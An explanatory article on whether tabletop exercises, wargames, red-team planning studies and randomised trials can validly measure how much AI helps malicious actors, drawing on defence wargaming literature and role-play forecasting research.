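# Can tabletop exercises and wargames produce valid evidence about AI misuse uplift?

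## What is misuse uplift, and which exercises are used to study it?

Misuse uplift is how much AI increases a malicious actor's chance of success, or the harm done, compared with the same actor without AI. Researchers use the term mostly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and mostly for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The size of the uplift matters because several AI companies have committed to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability at which ordinary protections no longer suffice. For instance, Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for cyberattacks applies once a model gives attackers "sufficient uplift" (quoted in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

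Researchers cannot measure uplift directly, because real attackers do not take part in studies, biological attacks are rare, and no ethics board would approve an experiment in which someone builds a biological weapon. They use simulations instead. In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss how they would respond to a scenario whose events the organisers have mostly written in advance. In a wargame, the decisions of human players change what happens next. Other studies ask people to draft an attack on paper, or to carry out harmless tasks that resemble parts of one.

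### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is either the difference s1 − s0 or the ratio s1/s0, where s0 is the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI and s1 is the chance that it succeeds with AI. If the chance rises from 2% to 6%, the difference is 4 percentage points and the ratio is 3.

The ratio and the difference can rank the same two cases in opposite orders. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1% and an expert's from 30% to 45%. The ratio is larger for the novice (10 against 1.5), but the difference is larger for the expert (15 percentage points against 0.9). If both make the same number of attempts and each success does the same damage, helping the expert adds more harm. A ratio is therefore of little use for judging danger without its baseline.

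Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, nonetheless prefer the ratio because it has no units, so it can be compared across tasks. They apply it to any measure of performance, such as accuracy or a quality score, and not only to the chance of success. But a plan that scores 6 out of 10 is not necessarily twice as likely to work as one that scores 3. When unaided people cannot do the task at all, s0 is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small sample, however, it may be chance that no unaided participant succeeds. If none of 20 does, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

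Researchers can't observe the same person making the same attempt for the first time both with and without AI, so they use a control condition, a comparison group that is the same in everything except access to AI. They must also decide what the control group may use instead. Vaccaro and colleagues allow search engines, documentation and ordinary software, since attackers already have those. They also add a run in which the AI works alone, to catch cases where the human only passes on its answer. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run such comparisons, with control groups that ranged from basic internet search to access to human experts. Several also found it hard to arrange a condition without AI because so many everyday tools now include it. If the control group can use an older chatbot, the study measures only what the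 newer one adds.

Organizations have used "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents that the research institute RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI Safety Institute has reserved it for help to bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for the change in performance from one model version to the next. Paskov and colleagues call the label a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. AI can even make s1 lower than s0, since a confident wrong answer may set a novice back by weeks.

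### The risk chain

A higher chance of success matters only in combination with how often people try and how much damage they do. A simple risk chain puts the three together:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

"Expected" here means the average over many imagined years. Anterola and colleagues calculate this product for each type of attack, with and without AI, and add up the differences.

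Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 5 attempts at misuse a year. Without AI, each has a 2% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 a year, or one a decade. With AI, the chance rises to 6%, and the expected number rises to 0.3 a year, or about one every three years and four months. If harm per success stays the same, expected harm triples. If AI also leads more people to try, and attempts double to 10, the expected number of successes rises to 0.6 a year, six times the starting figure. A study that measured only the chance of success would miss the part of this increase that comes from the extra attempts.

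AI can change every factor in the chain. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. They distinguish "volume uplift" (more attacks), "efficacy uplift" (a better chance of success per attack) and "target uplift" (the ability to attack richer or better-defended victims, which raises the harm per success). The number of attempts depends partly on what they cost. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that criminals seeking money will probably adopt AI if it makes their existing operations substantially cheaper, which could happen even if each attack is no more likely to work.

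Most attacks need several steps in a row, so Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of the steps, each on the condition that the earlier ones worked. Suppose the 2% above comes from three steps with chances of 20%, 50% and 20%. If AI raises the chance of the first step, planning, from 20% to 60% and doesn't change the others, the chance of the whole attack rises from 2% to 6%. Both chances triple, but the planning step gains 40 percentage points and the attack gains only 4. When an attacker has alternative routes, the ratio shrinks too. Suppose one route works half the time and another works 10% of the time, and the two succeed or fail independently. Tripling the weaker one to 30% raises the chance that at least one works only from 55% to 65%. Most studies test a single step or a single route, so their results need to be converted in this way before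 they can be used to estimate risk.

### From talk to tasks

Five types of exercise supply most of the evidence. Adjudication means deciding what results from the players' choices, either by rules or by a referee's judgement. A red team is a group that organisers assign to think or act as the attacker.

| Exercise | Who plays | What organisers fix in advance | What they record | Factor it could inform |
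|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar-style tabletop exercise | Officials, emergency responders, company staff | The scenario and nearly all its events, usually including a successful attack | Discussion, gaps in plans | Harm per success |
| Adjudicated wargame | Attacker and defender teams, with a referee | Starting situation, roles, rules | Moves, players' reasons, rulings | Attempts (whether, whom and how to attack); harm per success |
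| Attack-planning study | Red teams with and without AI | Goal, time limit, tools, scoring scheme | Written plans, experts' scores | Chance of success, at the planning stage |
| Repeated experimental wargame | Many players; chance decides which version each gets | Everything except one feature that differs between versions | Every move, often by computer | Attempts: how AI changes the decision to attack |
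| Trial with real tasks | Novices or experts; chance decides who gets AI | Tasks, equipment, time, AI model | Steps completed, errors, time taken | Chance of success, for the steps in the trial |

These exercises are ordered roughly by realism, judged by how much of an attack anyone carries out. FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises*, a training page from the US emergency-management agency, uses a similar order, from seminars to full-scale exercises that deploy real people and equipment, although its full-scale exercises rehearse responding to a disaster rather than causing one. The experimental wargame fits the order badly because it gives up realism to gain control.

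In a tabletop exercise, the attack has usually happened before the discussion starts. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) defines the format as a facilitator-led discussion of a scenario, held in a "no-fault environment" and ending in a report that suggests changes to plans. If the script has a group using a chatbot to make a pathogen and release it, players can show how hospitals and ministries would cope, which is relevant to the amount of harm, but not whether the chatbot would have helped, because the script has already set s1 to 100%.

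In a wargame, the attacker makes decisions. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, define wargames by four features: human players, immersion in a scenario, rules, and outcomes that follow from what the players do. Someone still has to decide whether an attack works. In *Article Review 157*, a review of their article, Tecott (2022) points out that referees often work hastily and out of sight, with their own teaching or research aims, and sometimes steer the game where they want it to go. In a game about AI misuse, an attack's chance of success therefore largely reflects what the referee or rule-writer already believed. The players contribute their choices about whether to attack, which target to pick, and whether to use AI.

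Wong and Heath (2021), in *Is the Department of Defense Making Enough Progress in Wargaming?*, argue that people who take a static scenario and submit a plan, with no adjudication, are planning rather than wargaming because they face no thinking opponent. By this strict standard, an attack-planning study is not a wargame. That is less of a problem for uplift research, because the researchers want to compare the plans, though a better plan improves only one step in an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) surveys earlier work, including one study that randomly gave 15 red-team cells either the web alone or the web plus a language model, and another with 50 experts and 50 students.

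Experimental wargames apply the methods of laboratory experiments to wargaming. In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) describe the requirements: random assignment, repetition under the same conditions, one change at a time, thorough recording, and a set-up that does not steer players towards the expected answer. Their game, SIGNAL, has three fictional countries with nuclear weapons, and thousands of people have played it. In a version about AI misuse, researchers could give AI to half the attackers and compare how often each half attacks. Letchford and colleagues acknowledge that this approach limits how complex the scenario can be, because cause and effect must remain visible.

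In a trial with real tasks, participants carry out practical work, such as handling samples at a laboratory bench or breaking into a test network. Most of these trials are randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to conditions by chance so that differences in outcome can be attributed to the condition. The tasks are safe substitutes for dangerous ones, so Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that results on a safe task predict results on similar tasks before anyone applies those results to a dangerous one.

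Trials also need to be larger when success is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 2% to 6%, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 370 people in each group. For the 95% chance of detection that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, it needs about 620. The median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants in total. This is one reason to score the intermediate steps, where success is more common. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for several measurements along a protocol for a different reason, which is that they show how AI changes what people do, while a single verdict of "uplift" or "no uplift" hides this.

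None of the five gives the number of real-world attempts per year. Murray and colleagues take their baseline from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review.

### Four kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which a study supports a given conclusion, so its validity can differ greatly from one conclusion to another.

*Internal validity* is how well a study supports the claim that one thing caused another within the study. An attack-planning study loses internal validity if the team without AI secretly uses a chatbot. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected far more of this cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group probably cannot get the drug. A one-off tabletop exercise has almost no internal validity for claims about the effect of AI, because it has no comparison group.

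*External validity* is how far a result holds for other people and settings, especially real attackers. For example, a red team of biology students may give up after a weekend on a problem that a committed terrorist group would work on for a year. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue that wargames come closer to real decisions than surveys do because they offer immersion, expert players and consequences. Tecott accepts that this may be true but calls it a leap to conclude that players behave as leaders would with millions of lives at stake.

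*Construct validity* is how well a study measures what it claims to measure. If judges rate an AI-assisted attack plan higher because it is long and fluent, their score measures the writing rather than the plan's chance of working.

*Predictive validity* is how often a method's forecasts match what later happens. If most attackers in a wargame use AI for phishing emails and few use it to find software flaws, researchers can compare that forecast with incident reports from the following years. For rare attacks, this check is very slow. In the invented case above, there are 25 attempts in five years, and the chance that all of them fail is about 60% without AI and about 21% with it. Five years without a successful attack would therefore be only weak evidence that AI had made no difference.

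Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a well-proven effect on a badly chosen measure as "a credible answer to the wrong question". It proposes a standard form for claims, which specifies the people, the task, their access to AI, the outcome measured, the size and uncertainty of the change, the comparison, and the time period. Few claims about uplift based on a tabletop exercise could be supported if they were written in this form.

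### Training, exploration and measurement

Organisers may use tabletop exercises and wargames to train people, explore a problem, or estimate a quantity. Many exercises are not designed to measure anything, and an exercise can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

Training succeeds if participants leave better prepared, with clearer roles and corrected plans. But Wong and Heath found little or no empirical research showing that wargames improve learning or problem-solving, and they warn of "negative learning", in which players take away false lessons. For example, officials who watch a scripted chatbot guide an amateur to a working weapon may get useful practice in their own duties but leave with an untested belief about s1.

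Exploration means finding possibilities and questions that nobody had listed. RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) argues that a wargame cannot prove a theory, because it involves too many variables, but that designing one makes vague ideas concrete by forcing designers to specify who acts, on what information, and how fast. A single run can be enough for exploration. If one team spots a route that the organisers missed, the route exists, even if other teams would rarely find it. The US Defense Department uses wargames largely in this way, to gain insight alongside modelling and military exercises, according to *Defense Analysis* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

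Measurement requires an estimate with a known margin of error, so researchers need a comparison group, repetition and an outcome chosen beforehand. These requirements conflict with the other two purposes. In Tecott's example, a designer who wants players to come away more worried that conventional fighting could turn nuclear will build a different game from a scholar who wants to know how cyberattacks affect that risk. Similarly, a referee who lets the AI-assisted attack succeed so that the defenders get some practice makes the estimate unreliable. A trial narrow enough to time people at one laboratory technique also won't reveal an attack route its designers overlooked. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on the pathways nobody studied.

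## What kind of knowledge do defence wargamers say a game can give?

Armed forces were debating what wargames can prove long before AI misuse became a concern, and most of the arguments apply here too. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) is one of the fullest treatments. Rubel, a retired naval aviator who chaired the wargaming department of the US Naval War College at the time, argues that games can yield valid knowledge but also "valid-looking garbage", and that few of the people who run games or rely on them know how to tell the two apart.

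### Valid knowledge and "valid-looking garbage"

Rubel counts knowledge as valid if it matches the world well enough to help someone solve a problem. The knowledge a game produces is at best "indicative". It points to possibilities and to potential causes and effects, but a person still has to judge whether these hold outside the game.

The reason lies in the sort of problem that games address. Rubel borrows a scale from John Hanley, another wargaming theorist, who sorts problems by what people do not know about them. At the bottom are problems where an engineer knows everything that matters. Next are problems where the starting position is uncertain but analysts know the odds, such as where a submarine is hiding. Above those are problems where chance affects the result, and then problems where an opponent's choices do. At the top is "structural indeterminacy", where people understand too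 little to describe the problem in any of these ways. Rubel argues that gaming is the only tool that works on some problems at the top, and that because it is loosely structured, the knowledge it gives is too.

Misuse uplift involves several of these problems. Whether a novice completes a given laboratory step depends partly on chance, so researchers can estimate the success rate by having many novices try. A criminal group's choice of target depends on what defenders do. AI might also open attack routes that nobody has thought of yet. Finding these is a structural problem, and a game can help with it more than a trial can.

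Some knowledge from games does not need this caution. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive, a rule that existed outside the game. Similarly, when players in separate rooms run a command post over a real network, their communication is real even though the war is simulated. Rubel would treat records of it as experimental data, though usually from a single run. Likewise, if players in a misuse game put questions to a real chatbot, the answers and the players' mistakes in using them are genuine observations, but an umpire still decides whether the attack succeeds.

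Rubel offers no checklist, but the article contains several tests that a sceptical reader of a game report could apply:

- *Did anything happen?* A real game produces plans, decisions and results. If the record contains only what participants said, the event was what insiders call a BOGSAT, a "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table", and its findings are opinions.
- *Can an analyst trace each result to its causes?* Rubel takes this from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who wanted critics to establish the facts, trace effects back to causes and then judge the means that commanders chose.
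- *Did a fault in the game produce the result?* An umpire may read the wrong table of weapons effects, or a screen may show an enemy unit in the wrong place. Organisers cannot pass this off as the confusion of war unless they designed that confusion in.
- *Who or what decided the outcomes?* If rigid rules did, and the rules represent reality well, the outcome deserves some weight. Umpires who decide freely may start from the situation that the game's objectives require and work backwards to the events that must have led to it. Such a game can expose defects in a plan, but it cannot show who would win.
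- *Did the players understand their roles and try to win?* Bored, cynical or badly briefed players make decisions that nobody would make in earnest.

The Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000 failed in a way that few readers of its report would have noticed. Commanders on the American side, called Blue, had to act very fast at the start of a war to avoid catastrophic losses. A small group of experts working for the organisers played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, made quick, aggressive decisions. Blue struck first and won decisively, and the report praised fast, networked command. Rubel, who observed the game, judged the leadership's behaviour so unrealistic that the game did not support this praise.

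### Prediction, experiment or history

Most practitioners say that games do not predict. Officials across the US Defense Department told GAO that they cannot use a wargame to work out how many weapons to buy and that no single game should justify a major decision. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla et al., 2004), a study by seven designers at the Naval War College and the research centre CNA, compares analysing a game to writing history and says the analysis should be expected to raise issues rather than teach lessons. If Blue runs out of fuel in a game, planners have a reason to check the fuel, but they cannot infer from the game how likely it is to run out.

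This position is hard to hold consistently because, as Rubel observes, nobody would have a reason to play if the results carried no information about the future. Rubel's answer is that knowledge can improve the odds of a good decision without forecasting what will happen. Pentagon officials deny that games predict anything, but the department's joint planning guidance, quoted by GAO, goes further than Rubel. It says that games and experiments together supply "objective substantiation" and evidence for investment decisions. The Marine Corps has said that games, along with exercises, experiments and other analysis, underpinned its decisions to cut some types of unit and invest elsewhere.

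Another camp treats games as experiments that can establish cause and effect if organisers control the conditions and repeat the game, as the designers of SIGNAL try to do. Rubel accepts this for simple games about command and control. Most games run once, however, and *Wargames*, a book review by Downes-Martin (2014), describes a single game as one of many possible trajectories. Those trajectories can differ widely. In the 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at the RAND Corporation both built games about nuclear war. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and the social scientists held back, so people who saw only one group's games would have drawn the opposite lesson from people who saw only the other's.

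A third view comes from *Admitting what we know & knowing what that means*, a 2025 conference talk by Banks, who directs the academic work of the wargaming network at King's College London. Banks agrees that testing a general causal claim takes strict controls and many runs, and that most games have neither, but argues that science includes other kinds of inference. In single-case analysis, researchers look for a sufficient explanation of one outcome. Those who study causal mechanisms examine how different factors combine to produce a result, and what triggers them. In organisational modelling, researchers gather facts into one framework or classification scheme.

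In a misuse game, the equivalents might be explaining why one red team dropped a biological plot in favour of ransomware, working out how a chatbot's refusals push attackers towards other tools, and classifying the ways attackers could use AI. All would be useful, but none would give an estimate of an attack's chance of success with or without AI. Banks concedes that the benefits are more theoretical than empirical.

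A game can also be read as history only up to a point. Clausewitz treated the outcome of a real campaign as evidence of forces that no critic could see, because those forces had helped to produce it. Rubel rejects this inference for games because a game's outcome contains only what designers, players and dice put into it.

### Why a live opponent helps

In a 1987 essay, which *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things that* (2020) quotes at length, the economist Thomas Schelling grants that games motivate people and let them try out policies they would not yet propose seriously, but says ordinary analysis could in principle reach the same insights. He argues that games have another advantage, which is that they can bring up ideas a person would not think of alone. However rigorous or imaginative, a person cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him",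 because any idea on the list has already occurred to him.

The planner can get round this by involving a second person, who will think of different things. A colleague reviewing the plan would help, but an opponent has a stronger reason to look for what the planner missed, and reacts to the planner's actual moves, including ones the planner thought harmless. The opponent also shows how those moves look from the other side. Schelling's example is the 1962 blockade of Cuba, which mattered mainly for what it conveyed to the Soviet leadership.

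Designers can be surprised as well. A participant in early Cold War crisis games told the broadcaster WGBH that they had expected scenarios leading to the brink of nuclear war to be easy to write. One of the first games focused on the headquarters of the US nuclear bomber force, where the important decisions would presumably be made. After many games, nothing much had ever happened at that headquarters.

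For misuse, Schelling's argument is a reason to let a red team choose its own route rather than give it a script. The argument supports games about cyberattacks, where defenders can respond during the attack, more strongly than games about a secret biological plot, where the attacker may work on the biology for months with no one opposing them. A red team also has blind spots, and it will share many of the planners' if its members trained in the same places.

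### How games go wrong

Weuve and colleagues divide a game into ten elements, from objectives and scenario to analysis and audience, and list the ways each can fail. The list comes from the designers' experience and theory, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. They call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, provided those objectives are realistic for a game. By that definition, a game meant to win support for a doctrine can be healthy without showing whether the doctrine works.

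The organisation that pays for a game often has a stake in the result. Weuve and colleagues describe games whose outcome is decided in advance, so that a player who tries to win breaks the game, and reports that simply declare the concept validated. Officials at one military command told GAO that a game run by an aerospace contractor left them wondering whether the company was promoting systems it sold.

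A Military Operations Research Society (MORS) working group argues in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) that the opposite of a valid and useful game is one that looks valid and deceives the decision-maker, sometimes on purpose. The group borrows three risk factors that the physicist David Goodstein found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and they worked in a field where nobody expects individual experiments to be precisely reproducible. It considers all three "clearly present" in wargaming, but adds that risk factors do not prove deceit.

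The group recommends several remedies. Blue must be able to lose, and an independent board should review everything from the assumptions to the analysis. Sponsors may play Red, the opposing side, but should neither play Blue nor adjudicate. An AI company that sponsors an exercise about its own model could adopt these rules unchanged. The group also advises designers to keep a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, so that the sponsor can accept the results, without letting those preconceptions drive the design. Designers would probably struggle to do both reliably.

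Scripts damage a game partly by fixing its schedule. In an essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, Rubel points out that a military game, unlike a chess game, must end on a set day. Organisers who fall behind skip ahead, and each time they have to assume decisions that the players never made. The result is closer to a story told by the umpires. In a game about a biological attack, the obvious part to skip is the months of laboratory work, where an unaided novice may well fail and where much of any uplift from AI would have to occur.

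Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that adjudicators are dominant players whom everyone mistakes for impartial controllers, and that the usual adjudication methods become unreliable on novel problems for which there is little experience or data. AI misuse is a problem of this kind, since referees have almost no record of AI-assisted biological attacks to consult, as they would for tank battles. Downes-Martin also criticises the habit of treating the players' decisions as the main output. If adjudicators are players, analysts need to record and examine their rulings as closely as anyone else's moves.

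Software can hide the judgements behind a game's results. Rubel recalls a large student game in which Blue's air commanders kept complaining about the results. The staff investigated and found that the program gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night, a figure that dated from before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles. A table of chatbot capabilities would become outdated much faster, and using an AI adjudicator would introduce other hidden assumptions.

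Dice create a different problem. In a board game at the college, a small Red force scored a hit only when a ten-sided die showed a one or a two. It scored five hits in a row and badly damaged a larger fleet. The chance of that was 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. Analysts would recognise the result as a fluke over thousands of runs, but in a single run every later decision depends on it.

Finally, players can become good at a game without becoming good at the task it simulates. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who kept his radars off in a computer game until the software switched from two-minute to 30-second turns. He knew the switch meant that missiles were on their way, so he then turned on the radars and fired at the missiles. Rubel adds that players are more aggressive than real commanders because no lives are at stake and nothing happens after the last move. Someone who plays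 a terrorist for an afternoon likewise risks neither prison nor a year of wasted work, and in a game that is plainly about AI may use the chatbot just because it is there. How closely such players resemble real attackers is a separate empirical question.

### The games that everyone remembers

Wargaming owes much of its standing to a few famous successes. Major powers believed that gaming had helped Prussia win its wars of 1866 and 1870, and *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) recounts that the practice spread after those victories. The best-known success is that of the US Naval War College, which repeatedly played out a war against Japan between the world wars. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the actual war, later said that nothing in it had come as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks.

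The games repeatedly and correctly indicated that a fleet sailing to relieve the Philippines would need bases on the islands in between, the Marianas, Carolines and Marshalls. Even so, according to Rubel, advocates of a direct dash from Hawaii prevailed until the mid-1930s. Rubel calls such unwelcome game results "whispers" because they are so easy to ignore. The US Navy also combined the games with analysis and live exercises at sea, according to a series on interwar gaming published by CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation. That makes it difficult to say how much the games contributed to the later success.

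Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japan's naval staff rehearsed the operation in a wargame, and the umpires revived a Japanese carrier that American bombers had sunk. Rubel defends this decision, which historians often cite as proof of arrogance. A lucky dice roll had given a hit to high-flying level bombers, which in practice rarely hit ships, so the correction made the game more realistic. The real failure was that the staff changed nothing when someone asked during the game what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese force while it was attacking Midway. The plan depended on surprise, there was no time to write another, and the staff did not even order wider searches. American carriers did ambush the force, and Japan lost four carriers.

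Sixty years later, the US military ran Millennium Challenge 2002, a huge exercise that mixed live and simulated forces. Rubel, in an essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, classes it as a field exercise with some elements of wargaming. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping, then sank 16 of Blue's ships in the simulation with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what Red could do next, and Van Riper gave up his command in protest. The military later acknowledged in its official report that these restrictions had in effect scripted Blue's victory.

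Restoring the fleet was defensible, because thousands of troops were waiting to carry out the rest of the programme. But by Rubel's tests, everything after the restrictions was useless as evidence that Blue's concepts worked. Van Riper's first attack was better evidence, though only of a weakness worth checking. It happened once and depended on how the software represented the ships' defences, so it did not show that such an attack would usually succeed.

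These cases come to mind because they make good stories, which makes them a poor basis for estimating a success rate. Wong and Heath report that the Naval War College now runs at least 50 games a year. As an invented example, suppose a college runs 50 games a year for 20 years and each game contains ten notable events. If only 1% of those 10,000 events later resemble something in a real war by coincidence, the college will have 100 impressive anecdotes even if its games have no predictive value. A fair score would also count the game events that never came true and the real surprises that no game had shown. Wong and Heath note that wargamers keep retelling the interwar stories although the department lacks even basic case-study research on why some countries learned from their games and others did not.

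### An audit and a reply

The counting would be difficult, as GAO found when it reviewed the Pentagon's wargaming in 2023. The department had a central repository, but most organisations did not have to use it, and some officials did not know it existed or thought it was no longer maintained. The Army, the Navy and the Joint Staff kept separate systems that did not regularly share data, and some results were never recorded. Defence organisations also generally do not publish a game's full design and data so that others can replicate it. Schneider, in an interview with the Hoover Institution, describes having to do so as an academic for a three-year series of games.

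GAO also compared ten guides to good wargaming that defence organisations use and found 13 principles in common, covering design, conduct, documentation and analysis, but little ensured that organisers followed them. None of the armed services had a standard curriculum or qualification for wargamers, and officials had trouble finding people who could portray an adversary well. The Pentagon has studied foreign armies for decades and still struggles to staff its Red teams, so organisers of AI misuse games can expect at least as much trouble finding people who can portray a terrorist cell.

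The review made ten recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them. GAO has since closed three as implemented. The Navy now has qualification requirements for game directors, developers and analysts, and in 2026 the Naval War College developed a two-week introductory course. The Air Force and the Space Force have set education requirements. The other seven recommendations remain open, including all those on sharing data, keeping a common calendar of games and assessing the organisations that run them, so there is still no record that would let anyone check the results. GAO had received no progress report on any of the seven by December 2025.

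Some practitioners think this criticism focuses on the wrong thing. *Is It a Wargame?* (Sepinsky, 2021), a reply to Wong and Heath by CNA's lead wargame designer, argues that some of the most rigorous games have no effect on their sponsors, while hastily assembled ones can change how sponsors think. In Sepinsky's view, a game's value depends on the "ecosystem" around it: who attends, what research is done before and after, and whether anyone follows up. Even Monopoly could teach people about real estate if a good facilitator led a discussion of what it gets wrong. Critics also complain that nobody has shown that wargames improve thinking, and Sepinsky responds by citing a large body of research on learning through experience. Justin Peachy, another CNA analyst, says that sponsors need usable recommendations quickly and that a game's usefulness lies in its outputs, not its methods.

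This is a good reply for training and exploration, but for measurement it overlooks that a game can change minds in the wrong direction. The deceptive games that worried the MORS group were highly effective in Sepinsky's sense, since decision-makers acted on them. Peachy asks whether a game offers "a window into a useful reality", which nobody can judge from the game's output alone.

A better version of the argument is that games are valuable as part of a cycle of research. The defence officials and outside partners who spoke to GAO all said that games should be used in a series with modelling, live exercises and other experiments. The cycle can correct a game's mistakes, provided that the other methods can contradict the game. The interwar navy, for example, could test an idea from a game by sending ships to sea.

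Running more games does not by itself provide that check. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave a finding more weight each time it recurred across games. Its system mostly recorded the comments of senior experts, and the same experts attended game after game, so their repeated opinions were counted as independent results. Matching events can also mislead. Two games might both end with the loss of the same type of ship, one because the designers were testing its defences and the other because the umpires wanted some losses for the players to report. Rubel advises combining what different games reveal and ignoring how often they reveal it. Ten exercises in which a chatbot helps to build a weapon would therefore be no better evidence of uplift than one if the same few specialists had written all ten scripts.

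## Do people who play an attacker choose what real attackers choose?

The players' choices are the part of a wargame that isn't written in advance. Those choices are useful for studying misuse only if players choose roughly what the real person in their role would. Two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, tested this by comparing role-players' decisions in disputes with those of the real parties. The disputes were about pay, business and politics rather than crime or terrorism.

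### Six disguised conflicts

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, took six real conflicts, disguised most of them, and asked three groups to pick from a list of three to six possibilities the decision the parties had made. One group of 290 people, mostly students, relied on their own judgement. Another 933, also mostly students, acted the conflicts out. The third group was 21 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

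In a typical role-play, each participant read a description of one role and then a description of the conflict. The players met the people playing the other side and improvised in character until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within about an hour. Their decision counted as the forecast. If they had not reached one, they wrote down what they thought would have happened.

| Conflict | What the parties did | Guessing | Own judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
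|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | Government gave in | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | Supermarket chain accepted | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players demand 55% of revenue | Long strike | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Steel company's managers disagree over new plants | Bought two | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
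| Drug company faces a call to withdraw a harmful drug | Kept selling it and fought the ban | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses strike over pay | Compromise | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| *Average* | | *27%* | *28%* | *37%* | *64%* |

Each percentage is the share of forecasts that were correct. Role-players did best in five of the six conflicts, including the Dutch artists conflict, where only 29% of their forecasts were correct.

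The game theorists' lead over the students comes almost entirely from the drug company case. In that case, unlike in the others, the role-players all played members of the same company's board, and no one played the regulator or the patients. Without it, the game theorists' score dropped to 28%, about the same as guessing, while the role-players scored 61% (Armstrong, 2002, *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*).

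### Three more conflicts and a surprise about experts

Some commentators suggested that Green had picked conflicts that did not suit game theory. In response, Green looked up the kinds of conflict that game theorists had tried to forecast and added three matching cases in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005): an employee's pay grievance, a takeover battle between two American telephone companies, and a 1975 confrontation between Iraq and Syria over water from the Euphrates. Green also dropped the drug company case, which left eight conflicts.

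Role-players were right 62% of the time, compared with 31% for game theorists, 31% for students using their own judgement and 28% for guessing. The game theorists were right 75% of the time on the water dispute, but all seven of their forecasts of the takeover were wrong. When each group's most common decision was taken as its forecast, the role-players were right in seven of the eight conflicts and the game theorists in three.

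Few people expected this. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate each method would be. Their median estimates were 50% for game theorists, 40% for role-players and 30% for novices using their own judgement.

Experience of conflicts did not help much either. *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. The experts' unaided forecasts were little better than the novices', and neither group did much better than guessing. More experienced experts were no more accurate than less experienced ones, yet the experts were confident in their answers. Many estimates of AI misuse risk start from an expert's sense of what an attacker would do, so they may be unreliable for the same reason.

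*Elusive Conflict Experts*, a blog post about these results, suggests that the parties may be choosing partly at random so that opponents cannot predict them (a mixed strategy). That would limit how accurately any method could predict their decisions. It can't be the whole explanation, however, because the role-players predicted most of the same decisions.

### Why acting might beat thinking

Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, attributes role-playing's advantage in forecasting to the number of steps in a conflict. An analyst forecasting a negotiation has to predict one side's offer, the other side's reply, the reply to that, and so on, and the errors build up. Role-players don't have to predict these steps because they act them out.

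Role-players' accuracy doesn't seem to come simply from knowing more about the parties. Armstrong gave role descriptions to 48 pairs of people and asked them to discuss the conflict from the decision-makers' point of view before making a forecast. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had not seen the descriptions. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) tested the same idea on nine conflicts. Naval postgraduate students who imagined themselves in each party's position were right 31% of the time and second-year undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups who role-played the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

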